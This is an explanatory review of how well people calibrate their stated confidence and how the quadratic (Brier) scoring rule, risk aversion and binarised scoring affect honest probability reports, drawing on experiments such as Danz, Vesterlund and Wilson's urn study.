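# Getting Calibrated Confidence from Human Judges: Quadratic Scoring and Calibration Training

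## What it means for a judge to be calibrated

Calibration is the match between how sure people say they are and how often they are right. Suppose someone answers a hundred questions and says "80% sure" each time. If about 80 of the answers are right, that person is well calibrated. If only 70 are right, the person is overconfident, and if 95 are right, underconfident. Researchers often call a person who states such probabilities a judge, whether the task is picking answers or forecasting events.

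In 1906 W. Ernest Cooke, the Government Astronomer for Western Australia, argued that every weather forecast should carry a number showing how much weight it deserved. He checked 1,951 of his own forecasts and found that 98.5% of those he had marked as almost certain came true, compared with 78.7% of those he had marked as doubtful. *Calibration of Probabilities* (Lichtenstein, Fischhoff and Phillips, 1976), a review of the research up to that time, describes his results. Psychologists took up the question in the 1950s and mostly found that people did worse than Cooke. Since then, two remedies have drawn most of the attention: training judges, and scoring them with a formula that rewards them for reporting their true confidence. The best-known formula is the quadratic score, which is called the Brier score when written as a loss.

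### Calibration, accuracy and discrimination

Calibration is a property of many judgements together. A judge who gives a statement a 70% chance of being true isn't shown to be miscalibrated if it proves false, but is clearly miscalibrated if only 25 of 10,000 independent statements given 70% prove true. Lichtenstein and colleagues formally define a judge as calibrated if, over the long run, the share of true statements among those assigned a given probability equals that probability.

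Calibration differs from accuracy, which is the share of answers that are right, and from discrimination, which is the ability to give higher confidence to right answers than to wrong ones. Three hypothetical judges each answer the same 100 two-way questions, and each gets 70 right.

| Judge | Stated confidence | Answers right | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 70% on all 100 | 70 | 70% |
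| Ben | 90% on 50, 50% on the other 50 | 45 and 25 | 70% |
| Carol | 100% on 50, 80% on the other 50 | 45 and 25 | 90% |

Ann is perfectly calibrated, but she gives every answer the same confidence, which doesn't help anyone decide which answers to double-check. Ben is also calibrated, and he gives higher confidence to answers he mostly knows than to ones he is guessing. Carol separates her answers as well as Ben does, but when she says 80%, she is right only half the time. Carol's fault is easier to work around than Ann's because anyone who knows her record can read her 80% as 50%, while no such adjustment would separate Ann's stronger answers from her weaker ones.

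A judge who answers every two-way question by tossing a coin and reports 50% confidence each time is calibrated but useless. The same is true of a forecaster who gives a 30% chance of rain every morning in a town where it rains on 30% of days. Lichtenstein and colleagues saw this as a real hazard for anyone training judges, since a trainee can achieve excellent calibration by giving answers that carry no information.

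Judges can also show some discrimination without being calibrated. In *Principal investigators over-optimistically forecast scientific and operational outcomes for clinical trials*, scientists running trials estimated the probability that their own trial would succeed on its main outcome. The area under the ROC curve, a common measure of discrimination, was 0.77, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect sorting. Yet their forecasts averaged 59.6%, and only 43.3% of the trials succeeded. Their forecasts of whether the trial would close on time were much less accurate, averaging 72.2% when only 13.4% did.

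### Overconfidence and extreme probabilities

Overconfidence is a judge's average stated confidence minus the percentage of answers that are right. Carol's is 90 minus 70, or 20 percentage points. Because it is an average, errors in opposite directions can cancel. For example, a judge might say "100%" on half her answers and get 90% of those right, and say "60%" on the other half and get 70% of those right. Her overconfidence would be zero, even though her stated confidence was 10 points too high on the first half and 10 points too low on the second.

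A judge can give probabilities close to 0 or 1 and still be calibrated, for example by saying 99% and being right 99 times in 100. Moderate probabilities can also be overconfident, as when a judge says 60% on questions they get right only half the time.

The distinction matters most in forecasts of events, where the judge gives a probability between 0 and 100% that something will happen. Suppose a forecaster gives a 90% chance of rain on 50 days, and it rains on 35 of them. On another 50 days she gives a 10% chance, and it rains on 15. Her average forecast of 50% matches how often it rains, but her individual forecasts are all too extreme. She is always 90% confident in the outcome she thinks more likely, and that outcome happens only 70% of the time.

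A colleague might also say "90%" on 50 days, of which 35 are wet, but say "30%" on the other 50, of which only 5 are wet. His forecasts are 20 points too high in both groups, so he overestimates the chance of rain. But his confidence in the outcome he thinks more likely averages 80%, and he is right 80% of the time, so by that measure he is not overconfident. A claim that forecasters "overestimated" could describe either of these two people, so readers need to check which one is meant.

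Real judges can give estimates that are too extreme and also lean towards believing what they read. In *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025), 1,894 military and civilian national security officials from more than forty NATO allies and partners estimated the chances that statements about world affairs were true. Statements they put at 90% were true 57% of the time, and statements they put at 10% were true 32% of the time. Their 90% estimates were 33 points too high and their 10% estimates were 22 points too low, so they erred more towards belief than disbelief.

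### How well calibrated people are

The classic experiment uses general-knowledge questions with two options, such as whether absinthe is a precious stone or a liqueur. The judge picks one and states a probability of being right, from 50% (a guess) to 100% (certainty). Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980) summarise the typical result, in which answers given 70% confidence are right about 60% of the time and answers given 90% confidence are right about 75% of the time. When people say they are certain, they are wrong about one time in five, even though they are confident enough to risk money on their answers.

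Forty members of the armed forces studying at the US Defense Intelligence School, nineteen staff of a research institute in Oregon and a set of British undergraduates were all grossly overconfident, and their calibration curves looked much alike. The same bias is starker when people are asked for a range of values. If they give a range that should have a 98% chance of containing an unknown quantity, the truth should fall outside it 2% of the time. In the studies that Lichtenstein and colleagues collected, it usually fell outside between 20% and 50% of the time.

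How overconfident people are depends heavily on how hard the questions are. In a 1962 experiment by the psychologist Stuart Oskamp, undergraduates, trainee clinical psychologists and experienced ones read personality-test profiles of hospital patients and decided whether each man was a psychiatric or a medical case. All three groups were overconfident overall, and the undergraduates were the most overconfident, at 78% confident and 70% right. On the easy profiles, the three groups together were slightly underconfident, at 83% confident and 87% right. Researchers call this the hard-easy effect. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff saw that it arises because people lower their confidence too little when questions get harder. Across sixteen of their own experiments and part-experiments, accuracy ranged from 43% to 92%, while average confidence ranged only from 65% to 86%. More recently, *Normative study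 of 500 general-knowledge of true-false questions for Russian young adults* reported the same pattern.

Knowing a subject does not always make a judge better calibrated on it. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff gave psychology graduate students 50 questions on psychology and 50 on general knowledge. The students got 76% right on each half and were no better calibrated on psychology. But *Metaknowledge of Experts Versus Nonexperts* reports that experts in climate science, psychological statistics and investment were less overconfident than other people, though about as poor at discrimination by one standard measure.

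Researchers dispute how much of this is a real flaw in human thinking. *Naive Empiricism and Dogmatism in Confidence Research* (Juslin, Winman and Olsson, 2000) attributes much of it to hand-picked questions and statistical artefacts. The practical warning applies either way to anyone collecting judgements, because the questions people need judges for are often hard.

Weather forecasters are the best-documented exception. Across more than 16,800 US Weather Bureau precipitation forecasts from 1967–68, the stated chance of rain for the period just ahead differed from the observed frequency by an average of only 3 percentage points. The meteorologist Allan Murphy credited the forecasters' years of experience with probabilities and the fact that these were real forecasts made on the job. Inexperienced people sometimes do well too. In 1972, 150 Israeli students with no practice in stating probabilities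 forecast the outcomes of President Nixon's upcoming visits to China and the Soviet Union. Their calibration was close to perfect over most of the scale, and Lichtenstein and colleagues could not say why. In *Quantifying uncert-AI-nty*, people predicting each week's games expected to get 58.7% right and got 60.6%.

The most interesting exception comes from intelligence work, because it seems to contradict the survey of security officials. Mandel and Barnes (2014), in *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, took 1,514 forecasts with numerical probabilities from a Canadian intelligence unit's reports and had subject experts check the outcomes. Discrimination was excellent, at 0.94 on the measure where the trial scientists scored 0.77. The average forecast was within a percentage point of the actual rate of events. The analysts' errors were on the side of caution. Their probabilities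 were not extreme enough, especially on harder forecasts, which is the reverse of the hard-easy effect.

The two results conflict less than they seem to. The analysts were writing considered reports for policymakers, in statements they had framed themselves. The officials were giving their first intuitions on a survey of 30 to 40 items that someone else had chosen. Neither result reliably predicts how the same people would do in the other setting, but together they show that it is a mistake to assume a particular group is overconfident without checking. *Correcting Judgment Correctives in National Security Intelligence* warns that intelligence training focuses on overconfidence and almost ignores underconfidence, so it may make cautious analysts even more cautious.

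### Who relies on these numbers

Intelligence agencies have the most obvious stake in calibration. Analysts have traditionally used words such as "likely" or "could", which are difficult to score, combine or put into a calculation of expected costs. Partly for that reason, the US government's Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity ran a tournament in which research teams competed to give the best probabilities for world events. In *Confidence Calibration in a Multiyear Geopolitical Forecasting Competition*, Moore, Swift and colleagues (2017) report on the winning team, the Good Judgment Project. Its 2,860 volunteers made 494,552 forecasts over three years and were overconfident by only about 3%, mostly in their most confident forecasts. The organisers chose recruits, questions and incentives to get good calibration, so this result is closer to what is achievable than to what is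 normal.

Economists also ask for probabilities in laboratory experiments. They often want to know what participants believe, for example about how another player will act, and they pay for the answers according to a scoring formula.

More recent studies measure the calibration of people who check or act on the output of AI systems, where the judge's confidence determines whether a wrong answer gets a second look. In *Cognitive Performance Under AI Advice*, participants making workplace decisions with an AI adviser were on average 61.5% confident and 47.5% right. When the AI gave wrong advice with high confidence, they were 62.8% confident and 40.4% right. The scenarios differed between conditions, so the comparison cannot show that the AI's tone caused the gap. But a supervisor who used these people's confidence to pick out bad answers would have missed many.

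Lichtenstein and colleagues concede that in most real problems a fairly large error in a probability makes little difference, because the second-best choice is nearly as good as the best. The exceptions are decisions that depend on whether a probability is above a threshold. In their example, a doctor is choosing between two treatments, and the first is better if the chance of a certain condition is above 40%. A doctor who says 45% but should have said 35% gives the wrong treatment.

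### When a typed number is a belief

All these users collect a number that a judge typed in. That number reflects the judge's belief, and the belief is a fair guide to the truth, only if the judge understands the scale, has a reason to be honest, and knows how reliable their own judgments are.

The confidence that represents a pure guess depends on the number of options. It is 50% on a two-way question but 25% on a question with four options, so a judge who enters 50% out of habit on the second will claim knowledge without intending to. If the box on a two-way question accepts anything from 0 to 100, a judge who picks an answer and types "30" may mean that the other option is more likely, or may just mean "not very sure", and you can't tell which from the number alone.

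A judge's incentives affect how honestly they report their confidence. In 1951, eight forecasters in Salt Lake City gave chances of rain that were too high over most of the scale. Lichtenstein and colleagues suspect they were hedging, because the public is quicker to forgive a forecast of rain that doesn't come than a failure to warn of rain that does. Rewards can encourage honesty, but they also change behaviour in unintended ways. In a 1974 study by the psychologist Joan Sieber, students gave probabilities for all four options on a classroom exam. Students who knew the score would not affect their grade put all the probability on one option in 77% of their responses. Among students told that it would count, the figure was 90%, even though the scoring rule gave the highest expected score for honest probabilities.

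Self-knowledge is perhaps the hardest condition to meet, because ordinary experience teaches people so little about their own calibration. To find out how often they are right when they feel 90% sure, people would have to remember every such occasion and count their correct judgments. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman pointed out that nobody naturally groups events that way. People also misremember their forecasts. When the Israeli students later recalled their forecasts about Nixon's travels, they overestimated the probabilities they had given to events that happened and underestimated those they had given to events that did not.

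Failures of any of these conditions can look the same in the data. A judge who is right only 70% of the time when they type "95" may have misread the scale, may be choosing numbers to increase their reward, or may sincerely be overconfident. Clearer instructions would help with the first problem and a different reward with the second, while only the third calls for calibration training.

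## How the quadratic score rewards honest confidence

The quadratic score began as a way of grading weather forecasters. Under the grading schemes of the time, forecasters could often score better by choosing forecasts to suit the scheme than by trying to predict the weather. In *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, Brier (1950) proposed a score that forecasters who state probabilities can't game in this way. His colleagues at the US Weather Bureau had tried it for several months on six-hour rain forecasts. Some people objected to it at first, which Brier attributed mostly to misunderstanding, or to disappointment at how seldom anyone could predict rain with much confidence.

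### The rule and its two versions

Suppose a judge answers a yes/no question and states a probability q of being right, so that q is 0.8 for someone who is 80% sure. The quadratic score awards:

- 1 − (1 − q)² points if the answer is right
- 1 − q² points if the answer is wrong

The squared part is the loss, the square of the gap between q and the outcome, where a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Someone who says 80% gets 0.96 points if right and 0.36 if wrong. For a forecast, q is the probability that the event will happen, and "right" means it did. The Brier score is the average loss over many answers, so a judge with a high average quadratic score has a low Brier score.

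Brier's original formula gives twice the loss because it adds the squared gaps for both categories, rain and no rain. If a forecaster says 70% and it rains, the loss is 0.09 for the rain plus 0.09 for the 30% given to dry weather. Scores therefore run from 0 to 2. Most users now halve them, according to *A Penny for Your Thoughts* (Schlag, Tremewan and van der Weele, 2014), a survey of ways to elicit beliefs. Someone who always says 50% scores 0.25 in the modern version and 0.5 in the original, so anyone comparing published scores should check which version each score uses.

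Brier illustrated the formula with real forecasts for ten days, three of them rainy. The forecasts scored 0.19, or 0.095 in the modern version, which halves the original score. A forecaster who said "30%" every day would have scored 0.42, or 0.21 in the modern version. The real forecasts did better because they gave higher probabilities of rain to the wet days than to the dry ones, so the score rewards discrimination as well as calibration.

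### Why honesty gives the best average

Let p be the judge's true belief about the chance of being right, and q the probability the judge reports. With probability p the loss is (1 − q)², and with probability 1 − p it is q². The expected loss is therefore

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q².

Multiplying out the brackets gives p − 2pq + pq² + q² − pq². The two pq² terms cancel, leaving p − 2pq + q², which is the same as

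(q − p)² + p(1 − p).

The judge's report affects only the first term, which is zero when q equals p and positive otherwise. An honest report therefore gives the lowest expected loss, and any other report raises it by (q − p)². Economists call a score "proper" if stating the probability one believes gives the best expected result, and "strictly proper" if no other report does as well.

The second term, p(1 − p), is the loss that even an honest judge should expect. It is largest for a belief of 50%, so honest judges score worse on questions they find harder. Two judges' scores can be compared fairly only if they answered the same questions, or at least equally hard ones.

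This is how the numbers work out for a judge who believes there is a 70% chance of being right:

| Stated confidence | Points if right | Points if wrong | Expected points | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| 60% | 0.84 | 0.64 | 0.78 | 0.22 |
| 70% | 0.91 | 0.51 | 0.79 | 0.21 |
| 80% | 0.96 | 0.36 | 0.78 | 0.22 |
| 90% | 0.99 | 0.19 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| 100% | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.70 | 0.30 |

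A judge who is 70% sure does best to report 70%, because at that point a small change in the report no longer improves the expected score. Adding one percentage point of confidence gains about 0.006 points if the answer is right and loses about 0.014 if it is wrong. The loss is 7/3 times as large as the gain, but being right is 7/3 times as likely as being wrong, so the two balance. From any other report, moving toward 70% raises the expected score. Healy (2026) gets the same answer with calculus in *ExpEcon Methods*, a set of lecture slides on economic experiments. Zhang and Ding explain in *Scoring Rules* why the squares are essential. If judges earned the probability they gave to what turned out true, someone who saw a 60% chance of snow would do best to report 100%.

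Schlag and colleagues describe a market that has the same effect. A judge buys tickets that each pay $1 if an event happens. The ticket price starts at zero and rises steadily. Someone who thinks the event has a 70% chance should keep buying until the price reaches 70 cents and then stop. The stopping price reveals the judge's belief, and the judge's profit or loss matches the quadratic score apart from a fixed amount that the judge cannot influence.

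### Small penalties and lucky certainty

The table also shows that small errors lower the average score only slightly. The judge who believes 70% and says 80% loses 0.01 points on average, and would lose a quarter of that by saying 75%. The loss depends only on the size of the error, so it is the same for someone who believes 50% and says 60%. Exaggerating a 70% belief to 80% also loses as many points on average as understating an 80% belief as 70%. According to *Some Comparisons among Quadratic, Spherical, and Logarithmic Scoring Rules* (Bickel, 2007), the statistician Leonard Savage proved that no other proper score for two-way questions has this symmetry.

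Healy shows that any other proper score confined to the same range of points must penalize small errors less than the quadratic score does at some level of belief. The logarithmic score avoids this limit only because its losses are unbounded. Increasing the payment per point makes errors more expensive, but it also increases how much an honest judge can lose through bad luck.

Under the quadratic score, a judge who overstates their confidence can score higher on most questions and still finish with a lower total. Suppose one judge honestly reports 70% confidence on each of ten questions, another reports 100%, and both get the same seven right. On each of those seven, the honest judge scores 0.91 and the overconfident judge scores 1.00. On each of the other three, the honest judge scores 0.51 and the overconfident judge scores 0. The honest judge finishes with 7.9 points and the overconfident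 judge with 7.0.

Brier thought "a little experience" would convince forecasters who stated only certainties that they were fooling only themselves, and he was roughly right. If each answer independently has a 70% chance of being right, a judge who always says 100% is ahead of one who honestly says 70% about 15% of the time after ten questions, and about 4% of the time after twenty. Milder exaggeration takes far longer to expose. A judge who says 80% is still ahead of the honest judge about 11% of the time after a hundred questions, so few people would discover from their running total that they should have said 70%.

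### What the theorem assumes

The algebra shows which report has the best average score. It predicts what judges will report only if they want the best average, are neutral to risk (they value a gamble at its average payoff), and have no other stake in the outcome. A contestant who cares only about coming first, for example, may not want the best average.

Such stakes are common outside the laboratory. For example, a manager who will get a bonus if a project finishes on time may have to state the probability that it will. If her employer uses the number to decide whether to keep funding the project, she has a reason to inflate it that may outweigh anything the score pays. Even if nobody else will act on the number, she may understate it as insurance, so that she earns more from the score if she doesn't get the bonus.

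The proof also assumes that the question is fixed, so the score can reward picking a bad answer when judges choose which answer they are scored on. Suppose a question has four options, and a judge gives the best one a 40% chance of being right and another only 1%. If the judge reports these chances honestly, choosing the best option has an expected loss of 0.24, while choosing the unlikely one has an expected loss of about 0.01. Adding a full point for each right answer removes the incentive to choose a bad one.

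### How risk aversion pulls reports towards 50%

Most people in experiments will give up some average income to reduce risk, and the quadratic score lets them do so cheaply. Suppose each point is worth $100. A judge who is 70% confident and says so gets either $91 or $51, an average of $79. Saying 60% instead gets the judge $84 or $64, which lowers the average by only $1, to $78, but halves the gap between the two results. Saying 50% guarantees $75.

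Peysakhovich and Plagborg-Møller (2012), in *Proper Scoring Rules and Risk Aversion*, prove that under a broad class of proper scores, a risk-averse judge who maximises expected utility does best on a two-way question by reporting something between 50% and their true belief. The more risk-averse the judge, the closer the report is to 50%. Only judges who believe exactly 50%, or who are completely certain, still have a reason to report honestly. An employer who pays by the quadratic score could therefore mistake risk aversion for underconfidence, or miss overconfidence that risk aversion hides.

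Estimates of how much this matters vary widely. Bickel cites a 1971 calculation by Allan Murphy and Robert Winkler in which a judge who believes 90% should report only 64%. In his own calculations, he assumes a different attitude to risk and finds only minor shifts in many situations.

In *Is the Quadratic Scoring Rule really incentive compatible?*, Sonnemans and Offerman (2001) tested how much people's attitudes to risk shift their reports. They asked 21 people in Amsterdam to state probabilities for the quadratic score, then to choose among gambles with the same payoffs but known odds. They used the gamble choices to estimate how far each person's attitude to risk would shift a report. They dropped three people whose choices were inconsistent and corrected the others' reports. The correction moved 79% of the reports by five percentage points or less, which is reassuring, although 18 people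 is a tiny sample.

Later work by the same two researchers and others was less encouraging. In *A Truth Serum for Non-Bayesians*, Offerman, Sonnemans and colleagues (2009) developed a correction for attitudes to risk. In their experiment, as Schlag and colleagues describe it, people reported probabilities for throws of two ten-sided dice, so the researchers knew the correct probabilities and could measure the distortion, which was substantial. Many participants said 50% for a range of middling probabilities, and no correction can recover a person's belief when several beliefs produce the same report.

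Smaller payments may help. Schlag and colleagues cite an experiment in which lower stakes reduced the bias, but they warn that people can be risk-averse even over small sums and that tiny rewards may defeat the purpose of paying at all. Sonnemans and Offerman argue that asking many questions should also help in theory, because good and bad luck tend to cancel out in the total, but they note evidence that people don't always behave that way.

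### Paying in chances instead of money

The binarised scoring rule is meant to remove the effect of risk aversion altogether. Hossain and Okui (2013), in *The Binarized Scoring Rule*, keep the quadratic loss but use it to set the chance of winning a fixed prize. It works as follows:

1. The judge states a probability.
2. The experimenter learns the outcome and calculates the squared loss.
3. A computer draws a random number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely.
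4. The judge wins the prize if the loss is below that number, and otherwise gets a smaller prize or nothing.

A loss of 0.09 is below the random number 91% of the time, so the chance of winning equals the quadratic score. The judge with a 70% belief has a 79% overall chance of winning after an honest report and 75% after saying 50%. Saying 50% no longer gives the judge a guaranteed payment. Only two payments are possible, and anyone who prefers the larger one should want the best chance of getting it, whether or not they like risk.

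The idea of paying in chances is much older, and Healy traces it through work from 1961 to a 1954 book by Savage. Sandroni and Shmaya state the same principle for proper scores in general. Paying in chances doesn't solve the problem of outside stakes. The manager with the bonus would still value the prize more if her project ran late, and Hossain and Okui cite a proof that no scoring rule can correct for this without full knowledge of how she values money.

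*The Binarized Scoring Rule of Belief Elicitation* (2010), an earlier version of Hossain and Okui's paper, describes a test with 153 students at Hokkaido University. Each student saw how many balls of each colour were in an urn of 100 and reported the probability of a particular draw, once under each payment rule. The typical error (the square root of the average squared error) was about 13 percentage points under the quadratic score and 10 under the binarised rule. Students who were more risk-averse in a separate task reported probabilities closer to 50% under the quadratic score, but not under the binarised rule.

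The improvement was modest and came mainly at the low end of the scale. For a true probability of 10%, the fitted average report was about 17% under the quadratic score and 12% under the binarised rule. For a true probability of 90%, it was 84% and 85% respectively. Erkal, Gangadharan and Koh (2020), in *Replication*, confirmed the advantage of the binarised rule in an experiment where each participant used only one of the two rules.

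The binarised rule is also harder for a judge to reason about. To see that honesty is best, the judge has to combine the chance of being right with the chances of winning if right and if wrong. Hossain and Okui acknowledge an earlier experiment in which paying people in lottery tickets made them behave less like risk-neutral decision-makers than paying them money did.

The quadratic rule penalizes small errors only slightly. In *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility* (Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson, 2022), the prize was $8. A participant who believed an event was 80% likely had an 84% chance of winning by honestly reporting 80%, an 83% chance by reporting 70%, and an 80% chance by reporting 60%. Understating the belief by ten points therefore cost eight cents on average. When Danz and colleagues explained these incentives, participants' reports moved towards 50%.

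## How people misread a displayed quadratic score

A strictly proper score can still mislead the people who see it. Honest reports earn the highest expected score, but to see this, people must weight each possible score by its probability, and few do so when a screen shows them points. They are more likely to look for the biggest number or judge their last answer by the points it earned. Some of these shortcuts lead people to claim certainty, and others to answer closer to 50%.

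### The largest number on the display

Suppose a judge moves a slider to state her confidence, and two lines below it show the points she would get if right and if wrong. As she drags the slider from 50% to 100%, the first line rises from 0.75 to 1.00, the highest score the display shows. If she reads the display as a list of prizes, she will conclude that she does best by picking the right answer and saying 100%. The second line falls from 0.75 to 0, but this will worry her only if she thinks she might be wrong.

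A judge who reads both lines can make the opposite mistake. If she is 80% sure, lowering her report to 70% loses her 0.05 points if she is right and gains her 0.15 if she is wrong. This lowers her score by 0.01 points on average, because she is four times as likely to be right as wrong, but it looks worthwhile if she compares only the gain and the loss. If she ignores the likelihoods and adds the scores on the two lines, the total is 1 + 2q − 2q², where q is her stated confidence, and it is largest at 50%.

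The trade looks even better near the top of the scale. Danz and colleagues, who used the score to set the chance of winning a prize, give the example of someone who is 99% sure of an event and reports 89%. This raises her chance of winning from 2% to 21% if the event doesn't happen, and lowers it only from 99.99% to 98.79% if it does. On average, her chance of winning falls by one percentage point, the same as for any other ten-point error, but the loss is much harder to see here.

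### Feedback on one question at a time

Showing the score after each question creates a different problem, because no single result can show a judge that 70% was the right confidence to report. She can see only that a higher number would have earned more if her answer was right, or that a lower one would have if it was wrong.

When a judge says 70% and is right 70% of the time, seven results in ten seem to show that she should have been more confident, because each falls 0.09 points short of a perfect score. The other three lower her score by more, 0.24 points each compared with saying 50%, but they come less often. A colleague who says 100% when he is unsure and happens to be right sees the same perfect score he would get if he knew the answer. The running total eventually corrects these impressions, but for mild exaggeration that can take hundreds of questions.

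### Points with the wrong sign

Some versions of the score also give points that look like praise for a bad answer. Greenberg (2018), in *Calibration Scoring Rules for Practical Prediction Training*, discusses this problem from his work on Calibrate Your Judgment, an online program in which people practise on thousands of questions and see a score after each one. The version he criticises awards

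4q − 2q² − 1

points on a two-way question, where q is now the probability the judge gave to the option that turned out right. This is the 0-to-1 version of the score, doubled, minus 1. The table compares them, along with the Brier loss.

| Probability given to the right option | Points, 0-to-1 version | Points, version Greenberg discusses | Brier loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
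| 80% | 0.96 | 0.92 | 0.04 |
| 50% | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 30% | 0.51 | 0.02 | 0.49 |
| 20% | 0.36 | −0.28 | 0.64 |
| 0% | 0.00 | −1.00 | 1.00 |

A judge who puts 70% on the wrong one of two answers still gains 0.02 points. She loses points only when her confidence in the wrong answer passes about 71%. If she knows nothing and says 50%, she earns 0.5 points every time, half of what a perfect answer earns. With more options, spreading the probability evenly earns 1 divided by the number of options, so a judge who does this on a four-way question earns 0.25.

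The 0-to-1 version has the same problem, since it never goes below zero. Greenberg thinks the Brier score may be even less intuitive, because a perfect score is zero and higher numbers mean worse forecasts.

The score is still proper despite all this, because doubling every score or subtracting 1 from it doesn't change which report is best. It does change the judge's impression of how she did, and that impression is the reason a training program shows her a score.

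In user testing, Greenberg found that people expected to gain points when they had put more than 50% on the right option, lose points when they had put more than 50% on the wrong one, and earn nothing for a pure guess. Gaining points for a wrong answer, or losing them for a right one, could confuse them. He also argues that a judge should be able to tell within seconds whether a score is good or bad, because people may learn faster from an immediate reward or punishment. He bases this on studies of animal learning and acknowledges that applying them to forecasters is speculative.

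These observations from a developer's experience are useful, but they don't come from a trial. Greenberg doesn't say how many people he tested, and he didn't compare the calibration of users who saw different scores. His replacement rule, which gives a pure guess zero points, may well be easier to read without making anyone better calibrated. He also doesn't say whether the quadratic score's odd signs lead people to report too much confidence or too little. With the logarithmic score, people can lose an enormous number of points for one confident mistake, and he suspects that a few such losses would make them too afraid to state high confidence.

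### What happened when students saw the odds

Danz and colleagues ran a controlled experiment, which Greenberg's observations did not come from. They couldn't observe what participants really believed, so they gave them a belief to report. A computer picked one of two urns, Red or Blue, at random. Undergraduates at the University of Pittsburgh saw on a screen the chance that it had picked Red, which was 20%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 80%. Each student then had to state the chance that the computer had picked Red. An honest student only had to repeat the number on the screen.

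In each of ten rounds, the students made this first guess and then two more, after seeing the colours of balls drawn from the chosen urn. The payment rule was binarised, with a prize of $8. All the students read that reporting their most accurate guess would give them the largest chance of winning, but how much else they learned about the odds varied.

In the main version, called Information, two lines under the slider showed the chance of winning if the urn was Red and if it was Blue. The lines changed as the student moved the slider. After each round, the student also saw the chance of winning that resulted from each guess.

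Even with all this help, 41.5% of the first guesses were wrong, that is, they differed from the number on the screen. Only 15% of the students repeated the number correctly in all ten rounds. Most of the errors were too large to be slips, since the average wrong guess was off by about 17 percentage points. Despite the practice, the error rate was no lower at the end of the session than at the start. About a quarter of guesses were wrong when the true chance was 50%, compared with more than half for the other four values.

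The researchers then removed the odds in a No-Information version. The students still read that honesty gave them the best chance of the $8, but they saw no numbers about how the payment worked. They could ask for the details at the end, and only one of the sixty did. The error rate fell to 21.7%, and half of the students were right in all ten rounds. So most of them understood the task, and showing the incentives accurately had roughly doubled the error rate.

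There were three more versions, and 299 students took part across all five. One added to the Information display a calculator that worked out the overall chance of winning for any combination of belief and report. Another explained in words how the computer awarded the prize but gave no figures for the odds. *Belief Elicitation* (Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson, 2020) describes this version in more detail. In the last, called Feedback, the students began with no odds and, after each round, saw only the chance of winning they had earned.

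The table gives the error rate in each version. The last three columns cover only the rounds where the true chance was not 50%, and show which way the wrong guesses went. A guess "towards certainty" lies between the true chance and the nearer end of the scale, so if the true chance was 80%, both 85% and 100% count.

| What the students saw | Wrong guesses, all rounds | Towards 50% | Towards certainty | On the wrong side of 50% |
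|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full odds (Information) | 41.5% | 28.3% | 17.2% | 7.2% |
| Full odds and a calculator | 32.5% | 16.9% | 16.4% | 6.5% |
| Description in words | 24.5% | 10.8% | 13.1% | 3.8% |
| No odds (No-Information) | 21.7% | 5.8% | 10.8% | 3.6% |
| Feedback, first two rounds | 21.7% | 3.1% | 15.4% | 1.5% |
| Feedback, last two rounds | 34.1% | 8.7% | 27.5% | 4.3% |

When the students saw the full odds, errors towards the middle were almost five times as common as when they saw no odds. Errors towards certainty were also somewhat more common, but that difference could easily be due to chance.

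Risk aversion doesn't explain the pull towards 50%. The binarised rule is designed to remove its effect, and students who were more risk-averse in a separate task were no more likely to make these errors. One student kept their first guesses at 50% "because you get a 75% chance of getting the $8 anyways". That is true, but a student who knew that the chance of Red was 80% could have had an 84% chance of the prize by reporting 80%, so reporting 50% reduced the average payoff by 72 cents.

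The calculator showed students this, and it removed the pull towards the middle, but 32.5% of guesses were still wrong. It seems to have helped mainly the students who did well on a short test of whether people stop to check an intuitive answer. From these comparisons, Danz and colleagues estimate that about a quarter of the Information group's errors on chances other than 50% came from failing to combine the two sets of odds, another 37% came from something else about the incentives, and the remaining 38% would have happened without any odds on display. They also ran a check without any guessing, in which they gave people a fixed chance of Red and asked them to choose the pair of odds they preferred. Most people failed to choose the best pair, and they tended to choose pairs that belonged to more cautious reports.

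The odds seemed to matter no less when students had to work out their later guesses from the coloured balls than when they only had to repeat a number from a screen. Where the evidence left real doubt about the urn, students who saw the full odds answered exactly 50% in 11.6% of cases, compared with 2.9% for those who saw none.

Danz and colleagues also showed that the distortion can change a study's conclusions. They repeated a well-known 2007 experiment in which people add up numbers and choose whether to compete for pay. In the original, men were more confident than women about how they ranked, which helped explain why more men chose to compete. Danz and colleagues found the same result when participants saw no odds for the belief questions. When participants saw the odds, their stated beliefs bunched towards the middle, and the gender gap in confidence disappeared.

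### Do people just answer 100%?

People who see a quadratic score do not always answer 100%. When the chance was not 50%, only about one in six guesses in the Information group erred towards certainty, and that includes modest exaggerations. If the students had simply gone for the largest number on the display, they would have answered 0% or 100% every round. Experiments by Hossain and Okui and by Offerman and colleagues, who also gave participants known odds, found that reports under the quadratic score bunched towards the middle too.

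The Feedback group's results complicate this. The group's error rate rose from 21.7% in the first two rounds to 34.1% in the last two, as the students saw what their guesses had earned. In Danz and colleagues' own breakdown, errors towards certainty had grown by more than errors towards 50% since the start, and outnumbered them by about three to one in the last two rounds. Yet the paper describes the overall rise as a growing bias towards the centre.

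This is what one would expect if single results were misleading the students. Someone who correctly says 80% usually sees that she earned a 96% chance, and may well try for more. She never sees the two sets of odds side by side, so nothing draws her attention to the safe 75%. But the percentages represent only about 19 guesses against 6, and the group already leaned towards certainty in its first two rounds, before the feedback could have had much effect. The result justifies a larger experiment but isn't reliable yet.

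First-hand reports of judges defaulting to full confidence are scarce. One of the better ones comes from Joan Sieber's classroom exam, where students usually put all their probability on one option. They did this even when the score didn't count towards their grade, so the incentive can't explain most of the extreme answers. Participants in a 2026 experiment with blood cells also gave extreme answers when the Brier score set their pay, though extreme answers alone don't show that anyone misread the score.

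For *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) hired judges to choose between two answers by moving a slider with seven positions, from full confidence in one answer to full confidence in the other, with "abstain" in the middle. Each position had its own bonus or penalty. The judges stated more confidence than the researchers had expected. In a survey of 28 of them, several said they avoided abstaining because they disliked seeming indecisive or thought their job was to pick a side.

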